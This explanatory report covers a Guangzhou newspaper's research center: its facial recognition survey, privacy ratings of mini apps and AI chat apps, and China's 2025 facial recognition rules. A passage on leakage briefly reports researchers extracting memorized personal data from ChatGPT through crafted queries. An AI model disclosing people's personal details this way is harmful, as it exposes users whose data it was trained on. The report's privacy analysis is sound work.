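# The AI and privacy reports of Southern Metropolis Daily's Digital Economy Governance Research Center

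## The privacy research unit and its 2019 facial recognition survey

The Digital Economy Governance Research Center (南都数字经济治理研究中心) is a research unit of Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, in southern China. It surveys the public about privacy and artificial intelligence and examines how companies treat their users. It began under a narrower name, the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center. "Nandu" (南都) is the newspaper's short Chinese name, and "personal information" is the term in Chinese law for data relating to an identified or identifiable person. The center still used that name in 2019 and 2020, when it published a survey on facial recognition and a study of the privacy terms of small apps.

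Southern Metropolis Daily has been a daily tabloid since 1997. It belongs to the Nanfang Media Group, a state-owned company under the Guangdong Provincial Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, but it also relies on readers and advertisers for income. It became known for investigative reporting. Its best-known story, in 2003, was about Sun Zhigang, a young man who died in custody under a system for detaining people without the right residence papers. After a public outcry, the government abolished the system. The authorities also arrested several of the paper's senior staff.

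The paper had clear reasons to want a unit that tests companies, though these are inferred from its situation and are not stated motives. An app that collects more data than it discloses makes an investigative story, and a newsroom can repeat the same test the next year. Companies are also a safer target than officials, and state bodies were making the same complaint about apps. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported in *China's 'Mini Apps' Have Big Privacy Issues, Report Says* that China's state-backed consumer association examined 100 apps in 2018 and found more than 90 of them collecting too much data. In July 2019 the cyber-police of Guangdong, the paper's home province, said that over 1,000 apps were secretly reading or saving users' messages, calendars, conversations and locations. A party-owned newspaper that criticized apps for this was acting in line with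 official policy. Its ownership probably matters more when the subject is surveillance by the state.

### Rating the privacy terms of mini apps

The 2020 study shows roughly what the center's testing involves. The center examined 52 widely used "mini apps", small programs from outside developers that run inside a larger app such as WeChat (messaging), Alipay (payments) or Toutiao (news). Chinese users had come to depend on them during the COVID-19 outbreak for groceries, face masks and the "health codes" sometimes required for contact tracing. The center released its findings during China's annual cybersecurity week.

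According to Sixth Tone, 38.5% of the mini apps had their own privacy policy, 25% shared user data with third parties, 94% did not tell users how to opt out of such sharing, and only one asked users to agree to its privacy terms. Of the 52 apps, that is 20 with a policy, 13 that shared data and 49 without opt-out information. The 94% must be a share of all 52 apps, not of the 13 that shared data, because no whole number of apps out of 13 comes to 94%. Only three apps explained how to opt out, so at least ten of the 13 that shared data did not.

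Twenty mini apps had a privacy policy, but only one asked users to accept it. Many treated logging in as agreement. The center also found that a mini app's policy often conflicted with the host app's user agreement, so even a careful reader could not have known which terms applied.

Most of this is a transparency rating, which scores how much a company tells its users, not how safe its product is. A mini app can have a clear policy and still leak data, or have no policy and collect very little. The center also judged one practice directly, holding that mini apps had never needed biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan) to confirm who a user was. At the time, some residential compounds were using mini apps that asked for residents' names, government ID numbers and faces.

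### The facial recognition survey

In 2018 Robin Li, chief executive of the internet company Baidu, suggested that Chinese people did not care about privacy and would trade it for convenience. The World of Chinese (2021) describes the barrage of hostile comments that followed online. These comments were not a measure of how many people disagreed with him, and there was little other evidence. Caixin's *In Depth* (2019) says the center's 2019 survey is believed to be the first major study of Chinese public opinion on facial recognition.

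By then, facial recognition cameras were appearing in places where nobody had asked the people being scanned for consent. Caixin reported on systems hidden behind advertising screens in the elevators of Shanghai apartment blocks. A high school in Maanshan, Anhui province, planned classroom cameras that would catch students sleeping or playing on their phones and display their behavior on a screen, but it dropped the plan after protests. In the autumn of 2019, a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou zoo that required visitors to have their faces scanned at the entrance. From December, anyone who bought a SIM card had to register their face.

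The center surveyed 6,152 people online in October and November 2019 and published the results on December 5. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* lists the settings the survey covered as transport hubs, schools, residential complexes and shopping malls. The list does not include policing, so the center's figures are best read as opinions about those four settings. Police in several cities had already used face scans at pop concerts to catch around 60 suspects. Pew Research Center had asked Americans about police use in a survey that June.

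Several English-language accounts of the results differ slightly. Besides those in Sixth Tone and Caixin, they include Borak's *Nearly 80% of people in China worry about facial recognition data leaks*; Shead's *China* (2019), a BBC report; and a summary of the BBC's Chinese coverage by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, a research institute in New Delhi.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Account |
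|---|---|---|
| Want a way to view or delete their facial data | 83% to nearly 84% | Sixth Tone, Centre for China Analysis and Strategy |
| Worry about leaks of facial data | 79% to 80% | Borak, Sixth Tone |
| Want the option of traditional identification | 74% | Shead, Centre for China Analysis and Strategy |
| Worry about deepfakes (faked video or images of a person) | 65% | Borak |
| Find the technology convenient, or think it improves safety | 60% to 70% | Sixth Tone |
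| Worry that someone is recording their movements | 57% | Centre for China Analysis and Strategy |
| Worry about fraud or theft | nearly 50% | Centre for China Analysis and Strategy |
| Want the technology restricted | under 44% | Borak |

Most of the differences are rounding, but a few change the meaning. Shead reports that the 80% were concerned that operators had lax security, while Sixth Tone reports that they were concerned about leaks "due to a lack of security". These look like two translations of the same questionnaire answer and should count as one finding. The difference in how the 74% is described matters more. Shead says these respondents wanted to be able to use traditional methods, while Sixth Tone, which gives the figure as "more than 73%", says they would prefer alternatives to sharing their facial data. These are different opinions, since someone who happily unlocks a phone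 with their face may still want the zoo to accept a paper ticket. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy also describes a choice between methods, so Shead's weaker version is safer. Caixin puts the same answer at about 80%, which is probably loose rounding.

In a 2020 article about the mini apps, Sixth Tone reported that 90% of the survey's respondents had been concerned about how facial recognition systems use, store and share their data. That figure may come from a broader question than the one about leaks, or it may be an error, so it should not replace the 80%.

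The respondents mostly seem to have wanted the technology with conditions attached. If 80% worried about leaks and at least 60% found facial recognition convenient, then at least 40% must have held both views, because the two groups add up to at least 140% of the sample. Similarly, 74% wanted a choice of methods and fewer than 44% wanted restrictions, so at least 30% wanted the choice without the restrictions. A large part of this sample liked the convenience but still objected to the terms, whereas Li had treated convenience and privacy as a trade that people had already made. The center similarly recommended, according to Borak, that operators obtain informed consent when they collect facial data, which is much milder than a ban.

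### What an online questionnaire can show

These results describe the 6,152 people who answered and may not hold for China as a whole, because the center released its questionnaire online and people chose whether to fill it in. None of the five accounts mentions random sampling or weighting of the answers.

Take the 80% who worried about leaks. Had the center drawn its respondents at random from the whole population, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,152), or about one percentage point either way. That is an impressive margin and it has almost no bearing here, since it only measures the luck of a random draw. The trouble with a self-selected sample is that worried people may be keener to answer. Suppose a worried person is *k* times as likely to fill in the questionnaire as an unworried one, and let *p* be the true share of worried people. The odds in the sample are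 then *k* times the true odds:

0.8 / 0.2 = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If worried people are as likely to answer as others (*k* = 1), the true share is 80%. If they are twice as likely to answer, it is 67%, and if they are four times as likely, it is 50%. But people who distrust data collection may avoid online forms, and if they are half as likely to answer, the true share is 89%. Surveying sixty thousand people recruited in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not any bias.

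Some of the figures are more robust to response bias than others. The claim that most people worry about leaks would be wrong only if worried people were more than four times as likely to respond, which is a large difference. For the 57% who worried about someone recording their movements, a factor of 1.33 is enough to overturn the majority. It is therefore reasonable to guess from this survey that most people who are online worry about leaks, but not that most worry about tracking. People who are not online could not respond at all, and no assumption about *k* can correct for that.

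In 2019, Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,272 American adults. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,109 people in Britain online that year and weighted the answers by gender, age, region and social grade. Both samples were smaller than the center's, but they are better evidence about a national population. Weighting is an incomplete correction, because it adjusts only for the chosen traits.

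Other polls of Chinese opinion make the center's result more believable, though they don't confirm its exact figures. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore cites an Ipsos poll in which only 17% of the Chinese sample would accept unlimited use of facial recognition if it meant people lost their privacy, while 66% would accept it only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation. That is close to the conditional support in the center's data. In a separate poll by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, 76.3% felt that AI threatened their privacy. The school criticizes all such surveys as vague. "Certain circumstances" could mean nearly anything, so agreeing to the phrase doesn't show which cameras a respondent would accept.

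A later survey shows how much the wording of the question can matter. Beijing News Think Tank asked 1,515 people about particular places, and the South China Morning Post reports that 87.46% opposed facial recognition in commercial zones and 68.64% opposed it for entry to residential areas. Between 43% and 52% disapproved of it in hospitals, schools and offices. In the center's survey, fewer than 44% wanted the technology restricted. The surveys had different respondents and took place at different times, so wording can't account for the whole gap. But the same person could plausibly decline to restrict "facial recognition" in general and still object strongly to a camera in a shopping mall.

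### The law that followed

In 2019, many operators of facial recognition equipment did not ask people for informed consent. *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (金, 2019), published that December by the state news agency Xinhua, cited a newly released report on facial recognition in everyday settings without naming the report's publisher. In many places the equipment came with no privacy policy or user agreement, and in some malls shoppers did not know that cameras were filming them. They had little legal protection to rely on. The Cybersecurity Law counted biometric data as personal information but, as CSIS's *Coming into Focus* notes, did not discuss it outside the definitions section.

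China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, a general privacy statute, on August 20, 2021, and it took effect on November 1 of that year. Its 74 articles set out principles and rules for handling personal information and the rights and duties of those involved, according to *个人信息保护法企业合规启示报告*, a guide for companies from 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院, a financial media group's research institute. Later rules on facial recognition, translated by CSET at Georgetown University, cite the law as one of their legal bases.

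## Reports on generative AI: what companies disclose and what goes wrong

A generative AI service is a public product that uses an AI model to produce text, images, audio or video. These services add a new privacy concern to the usual ones, because the company may train its next model on whatever users type, say or upload. The text of the center's reports on generative AI, including any scores and case studies, was not available. The closest evidence comes from another unit of the newspaper, the Nandu Big Data Research Institute (南都大数据研究院), which published a check of AI apps and a survey of older users in June 2026. The institute did not score the apps, so its work can't replace the center's transparency ratings, but it covers many of the same topics.

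### Who trains on users' conversations

In late May 2026 the institute's researchers tested the latest iPhone versions of several popular Chinese AI assistants to find out whether the companies use people's input for training, and how easily a user can refuse. 欧阳 (2026) reported the results in *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？*, using the example of palm photos that people send to chatbots for fortune-telling.

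| App | Company | Trains on user input by default | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | Yes | Switch in the settings |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Yes | Switch in the settings |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | No | Leave the setting off |
| Qianwen | Alibaba | Yes | Contact the company |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Yes | No option |
| Wenxin | Baidu | Yes | No option |

Five of the six companies train on user input unless the user objects, and only two of those five provide a switch for objecting. Tencent, the sixth, requires users to opt in. Its "experience optimization" program is off by default, and the company promises in its privacy policy that people who join and later withdraw can keep using the app as before.

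ByteDance and DeepSeek also explain their practices in some detail. On a question-and-answer page about Doubao's switch, ByteDance promises to link the data only to a random ID, keep it from third parties and ask before using it for anything else. In a published description of how it trains its models, DeepSeek promises not to use the data for profiling or personalized recommendations. Baidu claims the broadest rights. In Wenxin's privacy rules, it reasons that de-identified data can no longer identify anyone, and it claims the right to use such data and to commercially exploit a database of participating users.

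All of this evidence comes from menus and documents, which can't show whether turning off the switch in Doubao keeps a conversation out of ByteDance's training data. The center's 2020 study of mini apps had the same limit. The check also covered only one operating system at one point in time, and a company could add a switch in its next update.

An earlier check by the newspaper found that several mainstream assistants did not properly explain how they handled pictures and voice recordings containing biometric information. It also found no requests for separate consent, meaning agreement to that specific use.

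### What the rules ask of a provider

欧阳 measured the apps against three documents that differ in legal force. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are binding regulations, under which a provider should obtain people's consent before training on their personal information. The national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 2025, but the "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't bind companies in the way the Measures do. The third document, a recent set of ethics guidelines for AI applications, is advisory.

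The standard and the guidelines are more specific. Between them, they call on a provider that trains on user input to offer a convenient way to turn this off, preferably no more than four clicks from the main screen. The provider should also tell users prominently that it is collecting their input and how to stop it.

Doubao meets the first of these demands because it has an opt-out. To use it, a user opens the settings, goes to "Privacy and permissions" and turns off "Help the model improve". That takes three taps if the settings open directly from the main screen, or four if they sit behind a profile page, and both are within the limit. Whether Doubao meets the demand for prominent notice is harder to judge. The switch's label mentions improving the model but not the user's conversations, and the page of questions and answers helps only people who already know there is something to ask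 about. Unless ByteDance also tells users about the switch somewhere more visible, many of them will never look for it.

DeepSeek's switch is similarly placed, under "Data management" in the settings. Kimi and Wenxin don't meet the standard because they have no opt-out. Qianwen lets users refuse by writing to the company, which is hardly the convenient option the standard describes.

An app could pass every test in the standard and still fail to obtain proper consent. Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society's institute for the rule of law, has questioned the practice of using people's prompts by default and leaving them to opt out. Liu argues that when a prompt contains personal information, the company should in principle obtain consent or have some other lawful basis. If Liu is right, Tencent's default is close to the legal minimum, and ByteDance's four-tap switch comes too late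 because the company has already begun using the data.

The companies' defense is that they de-identify the data. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, make training conditional on first encrypting the data and de-identifying it so that nobody can trace it to a particular person. If they manage this, Liu's argument is much weaker, because it concerns input that counts as personal information. But de-identifying a conversation is much harder than de-identifying an account. A user who asks a chatbot to write a letter to a landlord might supply a name, an address and the details of the dispute. Replacing the account name with a random ID leaves all of that in the text. A company can find and remove names and phone numbers, but a neighbor might still recognize the writer from the dispute. With a voice recording or a photo of a face, the content itself identifies the person.

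### Stanford's index asks a different question

The best-known transparency rating in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build products on. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time (CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

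The average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the year before and reports serious gaps in what companies disclose about their training data and environmental impact. Some of the fall may come from changes to the scoring. CRFM added indicators for new developments in the field and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. The addition of four companies may also have lowered the average. If those four averaged 25, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 47. The average alone doesn't show how much of the fall reflects a real decline in openness.

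DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in both the index and the institute's check, but the two measure different things. Stanford rates a developer on a wide range of disclosures, many of them mainly useful to researchers and policymakers. The institute looked at consumer apps and asked about one use of data. Three of the six apps it checked, or 50%, either leave training off or provide a switch, but that figure is hardly comparable with Stanford's 40. Alibaba, for example, could publish everything about the energy its models consume without making it any easier to refuse training in Qianwen.

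The institute's narrow check is the more useful of the two for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't help much with judging whether a developer is open about its models in general.

### How a conversation could leak

The main technical worry about training on conversations is that models memorize some of their training data. A model may reproduce a person's details when someone enters the right prompt, even if the company did not want to keep them. 欧阳 cites a 2024 case in which researchers used particular queries to extract hundreds of pieces of real training data from ChatGPT, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. The newspaper's reporters found that they could get some mainstream models to reveal a user's real identity over several rounds of conversation.

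The ChatGPT result proves that extraction is possible, but it is weaker evidence of the risk to an ordinary user's chats, because a model's training data can come from many sources besides its users. For a chat to leak this way, the company has to train on it, de-identification has to fail to remove some identifying details, the model has to memorize those details, and someone has to extract them. The institute's check mostly concerns the first step, the only one a user can do anything about.

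A user who turns off the training switch after six months may keep later conversations out of training, but this does not remove what the model has already learned from earlier ones. Qin Zhan, a cybersecurity professor at Zhejiang University, told a meeting on data protection standards that models retain user data in hidden form, so people's right to have their personal information deleted depends on finding ways to remove that data from models. This is harder than deleting a row from a database. The difficulty is a strong argument for Tencent's approach, which leaves training off unless the user turns it on.

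### What older users understand

An opt-out also helps only people who know there is something to opt out of. For *不说姓名就安全？钱没丢就行？* (2026), the institute surveyed more than 200 older people about AI and privacy and interviewed over 20 face to face. The sample is small, and the interviews are more informative than the survey. They show how people reason about privacy, but not how common each line of reasoning is among older people in China.

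Many of them believed that an AI app collects only what they tell it. A 62-year-old woman named Chen said she never gave it her name, phone number or address. But she used voice input because she typed slowly, and she was surprised to hear that her voice counted as information too. Others uploaded pictures of their grandchildren to edit or animate, without thinking about the faces in them. Some took care to photograph only objects but didn't know that a picture file can also record when and where they took it.

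Years of campaigns against phone fraud had taught these users to guard their names, ID numbers and bank details. Xu Yu'e, who teaches AI classes for older people in Wuhan, builds on that habit by telling her students that such details are "absolute privacy" and must never go into a chatbot. Feelings or an upsetting event, she says, are "relative privacy" and safe to discuss, because the AI cannot use them to pinpoint a person. The rule is easy to remember and probably prevents the worst mistakes, but it covers only what a user chooses to say. According to the privacy policies of several apps popular with older people, the software may also collect device identifiers, a list of installed apps, the contents of the clipboard, and the user's taps and searches. Some apps can use voiceprints to tell speakers apart when transcribing a recording. Xu's rule also allows a long talk about a family quarrel,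 which is the kind of material that most of the six companies use for training by default.

People who did see a risk tended either to guard only their money or to refuse almost everything. Deng, 63, was not worried about privacy because she thought nobody could rob her without her bank password and a verification code. Yun, 68, stopped using most of her apps, including those for taxis and food delivery, after fraudsters used a cloned voice and a swapped face to cheat a relative. Gao Wancheng, a legal scholar at Zhengzhou University, attributes this split to declining cognitive ability combined with increasingly complicated technology. That may be part of the explanation, but the products matter too. Liu, 58, was one of the few who at least glanced at privacy policies, yet she agreed to every request because the app would not work otherwise, which is a sensible response to that choice at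 any age.

The four-click standard would not have helped some of these people much. A 76-year-old named Wang worried about her voice and face, but her daughter had installed the app and granted all the permissions, and Wang did not know how to change them. A 58-year-old named Jin tried to read a privacy policy but kept losing her place. The policy was also in formal written Mandarin, and she is used to Cantonese.

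Careful users also have to find and understand two separate sets of controls. A company can still train on a user's conversations if the user has refused its app access to the photo album, and the app can still collect device data after the user turns off training.

Lan, 65, wanted to send a chatbot one photo, but the app asked for access to her whole album. She thought it should ask when she needed to upload something instead of requesting every permission at the start. Most apps let people choose between no access, limited access and full access, so she may already have had an option close to what she wanted, but the institute found that older users struggle to tell these options apart.

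## How the press, researchers and regulators have used the reports

Nearly all the known uses of the center's work are citations, mostly of its 2019 facial recognition survey. Few involve official work with the center or a change to a rule or product because of its findings. Foreign news outlets covered the survey within days, and writers were still quoting its figures when China drafted national rules on the technology.

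### How the survey changed abroad

Four days after the center released the survey, the Los Angeles Times (2019) republished a Financial Times feature on China's surveillance exports. The feature attributes the survey to "Beijing's" Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center and does not mention Southern Metropolis Daily. Eight days later, The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) repeated the location, quoting the Financial Times. *China Restricts Face Recognition*, a later newsletter article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, also places the center in Beijing. Sixth Tone and Borak had both named the newspaper, and Davies (2021) also named it in *Losing Face*, a feature for the magazine The World of Chinese.

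The center may have had staff in Beijing, so the location isn't necessarily wrong. Leaving out the newspaper is the bigger problem, because journalists also use "Beijing" to mean the central government, and a reader could easily take the survey for a government study. That reader might then think the government was preparing to act on public fear of face scans, when the newspaper may have published the figures only because they were newsworthy.

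Some accounts also attributed the respondents' answers to the Chinese public as a whole. Borak's headline refers to "people in China", but most of the article refers to respondents. Biometric Update's *Survey shows Chinese citizens fear biometric data leaks, deepfakes* takes its figures from the South China Morning Post's version of Borak's article, but reports that almost four out of five people in China fear leaks. It also misreports one of the answers. According to Borak, 83% wanted more control over their data, including a way to delete it. Biometric Update reports that they wanted more control over facial recognition itself, which is hard to reconcile with the fewer than 44% who wanted the technology restricted.

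Within ten days of the survey's release, news outlets had summarized it in nearly opposite ways. The Financial Times feature said that most Chinese people approve of facial recognition for convenience and security but worry about privacy. *Chinese Citizens Not Comfortable With Facial Recognition, Scared of Data Leaks* (2019), from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, describes an "overwhelmingly negative perception". The Financial Times feature is closer to the results, since 60% to 70% of respondents saw benefits, but both articles should have limited their claims to respondents.

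The survey is better suited to rebutting the claim that Chinese people don't care about data privacy. The China Project cites it against this "common misconception", and Davies cites it against Robin Li's remark about trading privacy for convenience. A self-selected sample is good enough for this purpose, because nearly 5,000 people telling the center that they worried about leaks shows that the worry exists, even if it doesn't show how common it is.

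### What the 2025 rules require

In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, which took effect on June 1. These national rules address much of what the center's respondents had asked for or worried about.

| Respondents' wish or worry | What the Measures require | Limits |
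|---|---|---|
| A choice of traditional identification | Operators can't make face scans the only method if another would work, and must offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses (Article 10) | Other national rules can override this |
| A way to view or delete facial data | Operators must explain how people can exercise their legal rights (Article 5) and keep data no longer than necessary (Article 8) | The Measures create no new right to view or delete data |
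| Leaks | Facial data stays on the scanning device unless the person separately consents or a law provides otherwise (Article 8), and systems need protections such as encryption and access controls (Article 14) | Consent is enough to allow transfer over the internet |
| Deepfakes | No specific rule | The Measures cover identifying people, not faking their images |

Article 10 comes closest to the survey's findings. A zoo that could check tickets by hand may still scan faces, but it must offer visitors who refuse another convenient way in. In the survey, 74% of respondents wanted almost exactly this choice. But the exception for other national rules could be large, because a rule like the one requiring face scans for new SIM cards could take precedence over Article 10.

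The center had also recommended informed consent. Under Article 5, an operator must tell people prominently and in plain language who is collecting their facial data, why, how and for how long. Article 6 requires consent to be separate, voluntary and easy to withdraw, but an operator with another legal basis doesn't need consent. Withdrawing consent doesn't affect the legality of what the operator has already done with the data. Article 12 forbids anyone to mislead or coerce people into a face scan on the grounds of handling their business or improving service.

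The Measures restrict facial recognition in public places more than most respondents had asked. Article 13 allows facial recognition equipment there only if it is necessary for public security, and the operator must put up clear signs. It bans the equipment in private areas such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. *Opposition to Facial Recognition Technology Grows* (Mo, 2019) describes systems in shopping malls that analyzed individual customers' purchasing habits. A mall would struggle to justify installing cameras for that purpose under Article 13, yet fewer than 44% of the center's respondents had wanted facial recognition restricted.

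Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to processing facial data in China for research and development or for training algorithms. CSET, which published the English translation, calls this a loophole that permits "apparently unrestricted use" for those purposes. That may be too strong, because China's general privacy law should still apply. Even so, the Measures could require a company to offer visitors an alternative to the face scan at its door without protecting the people whose facial data trained the scanner.

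The regulator had also loosened the rules since its earlier draft. According to *China Restricts Face Recognition*, the draft would have required institutions to register once they stored more than 10,000 faces. Article 15 of the final version raises the threshold to 100,000. The draft also restricted the use of face scans to analyze people's race, religion or health, and to identify people in public from a distance, with exceptions for national security and for public or personal safety. The final version has no equivalent articles, and it omits the draft's rule that operators could verify identity by face only if no other method was available.

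That last change brought the text closer to what most survey respondents had wanted, which was a choice rather than a ban. But companies that sell or use the scanners would have wanted the same change, so it is poor evidence that the survey influenced the regulator.

The Measures do not cite any survey. Article 1 lists three laws and a set of data security regulations as their basis. A clause on legal authority is unlikely to cite an opinion poll, so the omission is little evidence either way about the survey's influence. An official's explanation of the draft would be a better place to look. Without something of that kind, the survey's influence on the Measures is undocumented, although the two are similar.

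### The zoo case and other pressures

The press was already reporting public objections to face scans before the center published anything. Eight days before the survey came out, Chen and Qu (2019) reported in *As facial recognition tech races ahead of regulation, Chinese residents grow nervous* that a software developer had argued with a Shenzhen hotel for 20 minutes before it let him check in without a scan.

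The best-known objection was Guo Bing's lawsuit against a Hangzhou safari park where he held an annual pass. He sued in October 2019, arguing that facial features were sensitive personal data that someone could leak or steal. In 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data but, as Davies points out, did not rule on whether collecting it had been legal. An appeals court also ruled in his favor in 2021.

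Guo's complaint was at least as close a precursor to Article 10 as the survey was. He objected to a business that gave its customers no alternative, and courts had to respond to him. The lawsuit may also have affected the survey's answers. CSIS credits it with setting off a widespread debate in China, and the center was collecting answers in October and November, so some respondents had probably just read about it. If so, the lawsuit partly shaped both the survey's results and the later rules.

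Public pressure had a clearer effect in schools. In September 2019, China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing drew heavy criticism online for installing scanners in two classrooms to take attendance and catch students dozing or talking. The education ministry responded that it would restrict the technology in schools and hoped they would be "highly cautious" with it. Nobody has documented a similar response to the center's survey.

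In late November, 27 companies, led by the facial recognition company SenseTime, also started work on a national standard for facial recognition. SenseTime acknowledged that the public was paying more attention to the technology's security problems. The survey came out the following week, so it can't have prompted this work.

After 2019, real estate companies used hidden facial recognition in their showrooms to identify first-time visitors, who qualified for discounts. In Nanning, according to Davies, about a dozen property owners gave their facial data to an agent who sold their homes without their knowledge and kept 10 million yuan. Cities began to write their own rules. Tianjin banned companies from collecting biometric data for social credit information, and Hangzhou drafted a rule to stop property managers from forcing residents to use face scans.

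With so many pressures toward the same outcome, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one survey, even with access to the drafters. In 2020 CSIS described the making of these rules as largely top-down, led by the government and large technology companies, with "limited means" for civil society to shape drafts. It cited the reaction to the lawsuit as evidence of public concern and did not mention the survey. From this record, I think the survey quantified a public concern that officials already had other reasons to notice.

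### Uptake of the generative AI reports

The center's generative AI reports have had much less visible influence. There is no known case of a regulator, a court or a foreign analyst of Chinese AI policy citing them, or of a company changing a product after a rating. The reports could have influenced companies without leaving evidence, since companies seldom explain why they add a privacy setting. Showing such an effect would require finding a company that changed its policy soon after a poor rating and, preferably, gave the rating as a reason.

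Joint work with officials is more plausible, because Guangdong already has an organization that could host it. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* describes a laboratory for the Greater Bay Area, the cluster of cities around Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Macao. Guangdong's internet regulator leads the lab with the provincial branch of China's national computer emergency response center, and the founders include companies, universities and media organizations. Southern Metropolis Daily would be an obvious candidate for membership, since it is a Guangzhou newspaper with a unit that tests AI products, but its membership is unconfirmed. Membership alone would not show that the lab used the center's ratings.

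### How independent the center is

The 2019 survey, whose most quoted finding is about leaks, partly fits the idea that a Party-owned newspaper can criticise companies more safely than the state. The Financial Times feature observes that debate about facial recognition in China often concerns leaks to third parties, whereas in Europe and the United States it concerns governments and companies that identify and track people. Almost everyone can discuss leaks comfortably, because the culprit is a thief or a careless company and the remedy is better security.

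Some scholars were more direct. Hong Yanqing of Peking University, who helped draft a government working group's report on data protection standards, told a forum in Beijing that there was "no point" in raising data protection with public bodies such as the Beijing subway. He wanted a debate about whether face scans there were appropriate and proportionate at all. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, attacked the subway's plans in a WeChat essay, warning that a "hysterical pursuit of security" had brought suppression and panic and complaining that nobody had consulted the public. South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China* reports that she later fought the installation of facial recognition in her own housing complex.

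Their criticism shows that people in China could question a public body's use of face scans in 2019, but not that a newspaper could do so as safely as a professor. The center may have held back, or it may simply have asked about the worries it expected most people to have.

There is also evidence that the center does not avoid scrutinizing the state. The survey covered transport hubs and schools, many of which are public, and it asked respondents about people recording their movements as well as about leaks. The newspaper had also challenged the authorities in the Sun Zhigang story, although the later arrests of senior staff suggest how risky such reporting could be. A fairer test would be whether the center scores government apps, such as pandemic health-code apps, by the same criteria as private ones.

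Money from a rated company could also distort that company's score, whereas party supervision is more likely to affect which subjects the center chooses. It is unclear whether any of the companies sponsor the center or its events, but even without sponsorship, large internet companies are potential advertisers in the newspaper. The center could address much of this concern by publishing its funders and the evidence for every score with each set of ratings, so that rivals and readers could check them.
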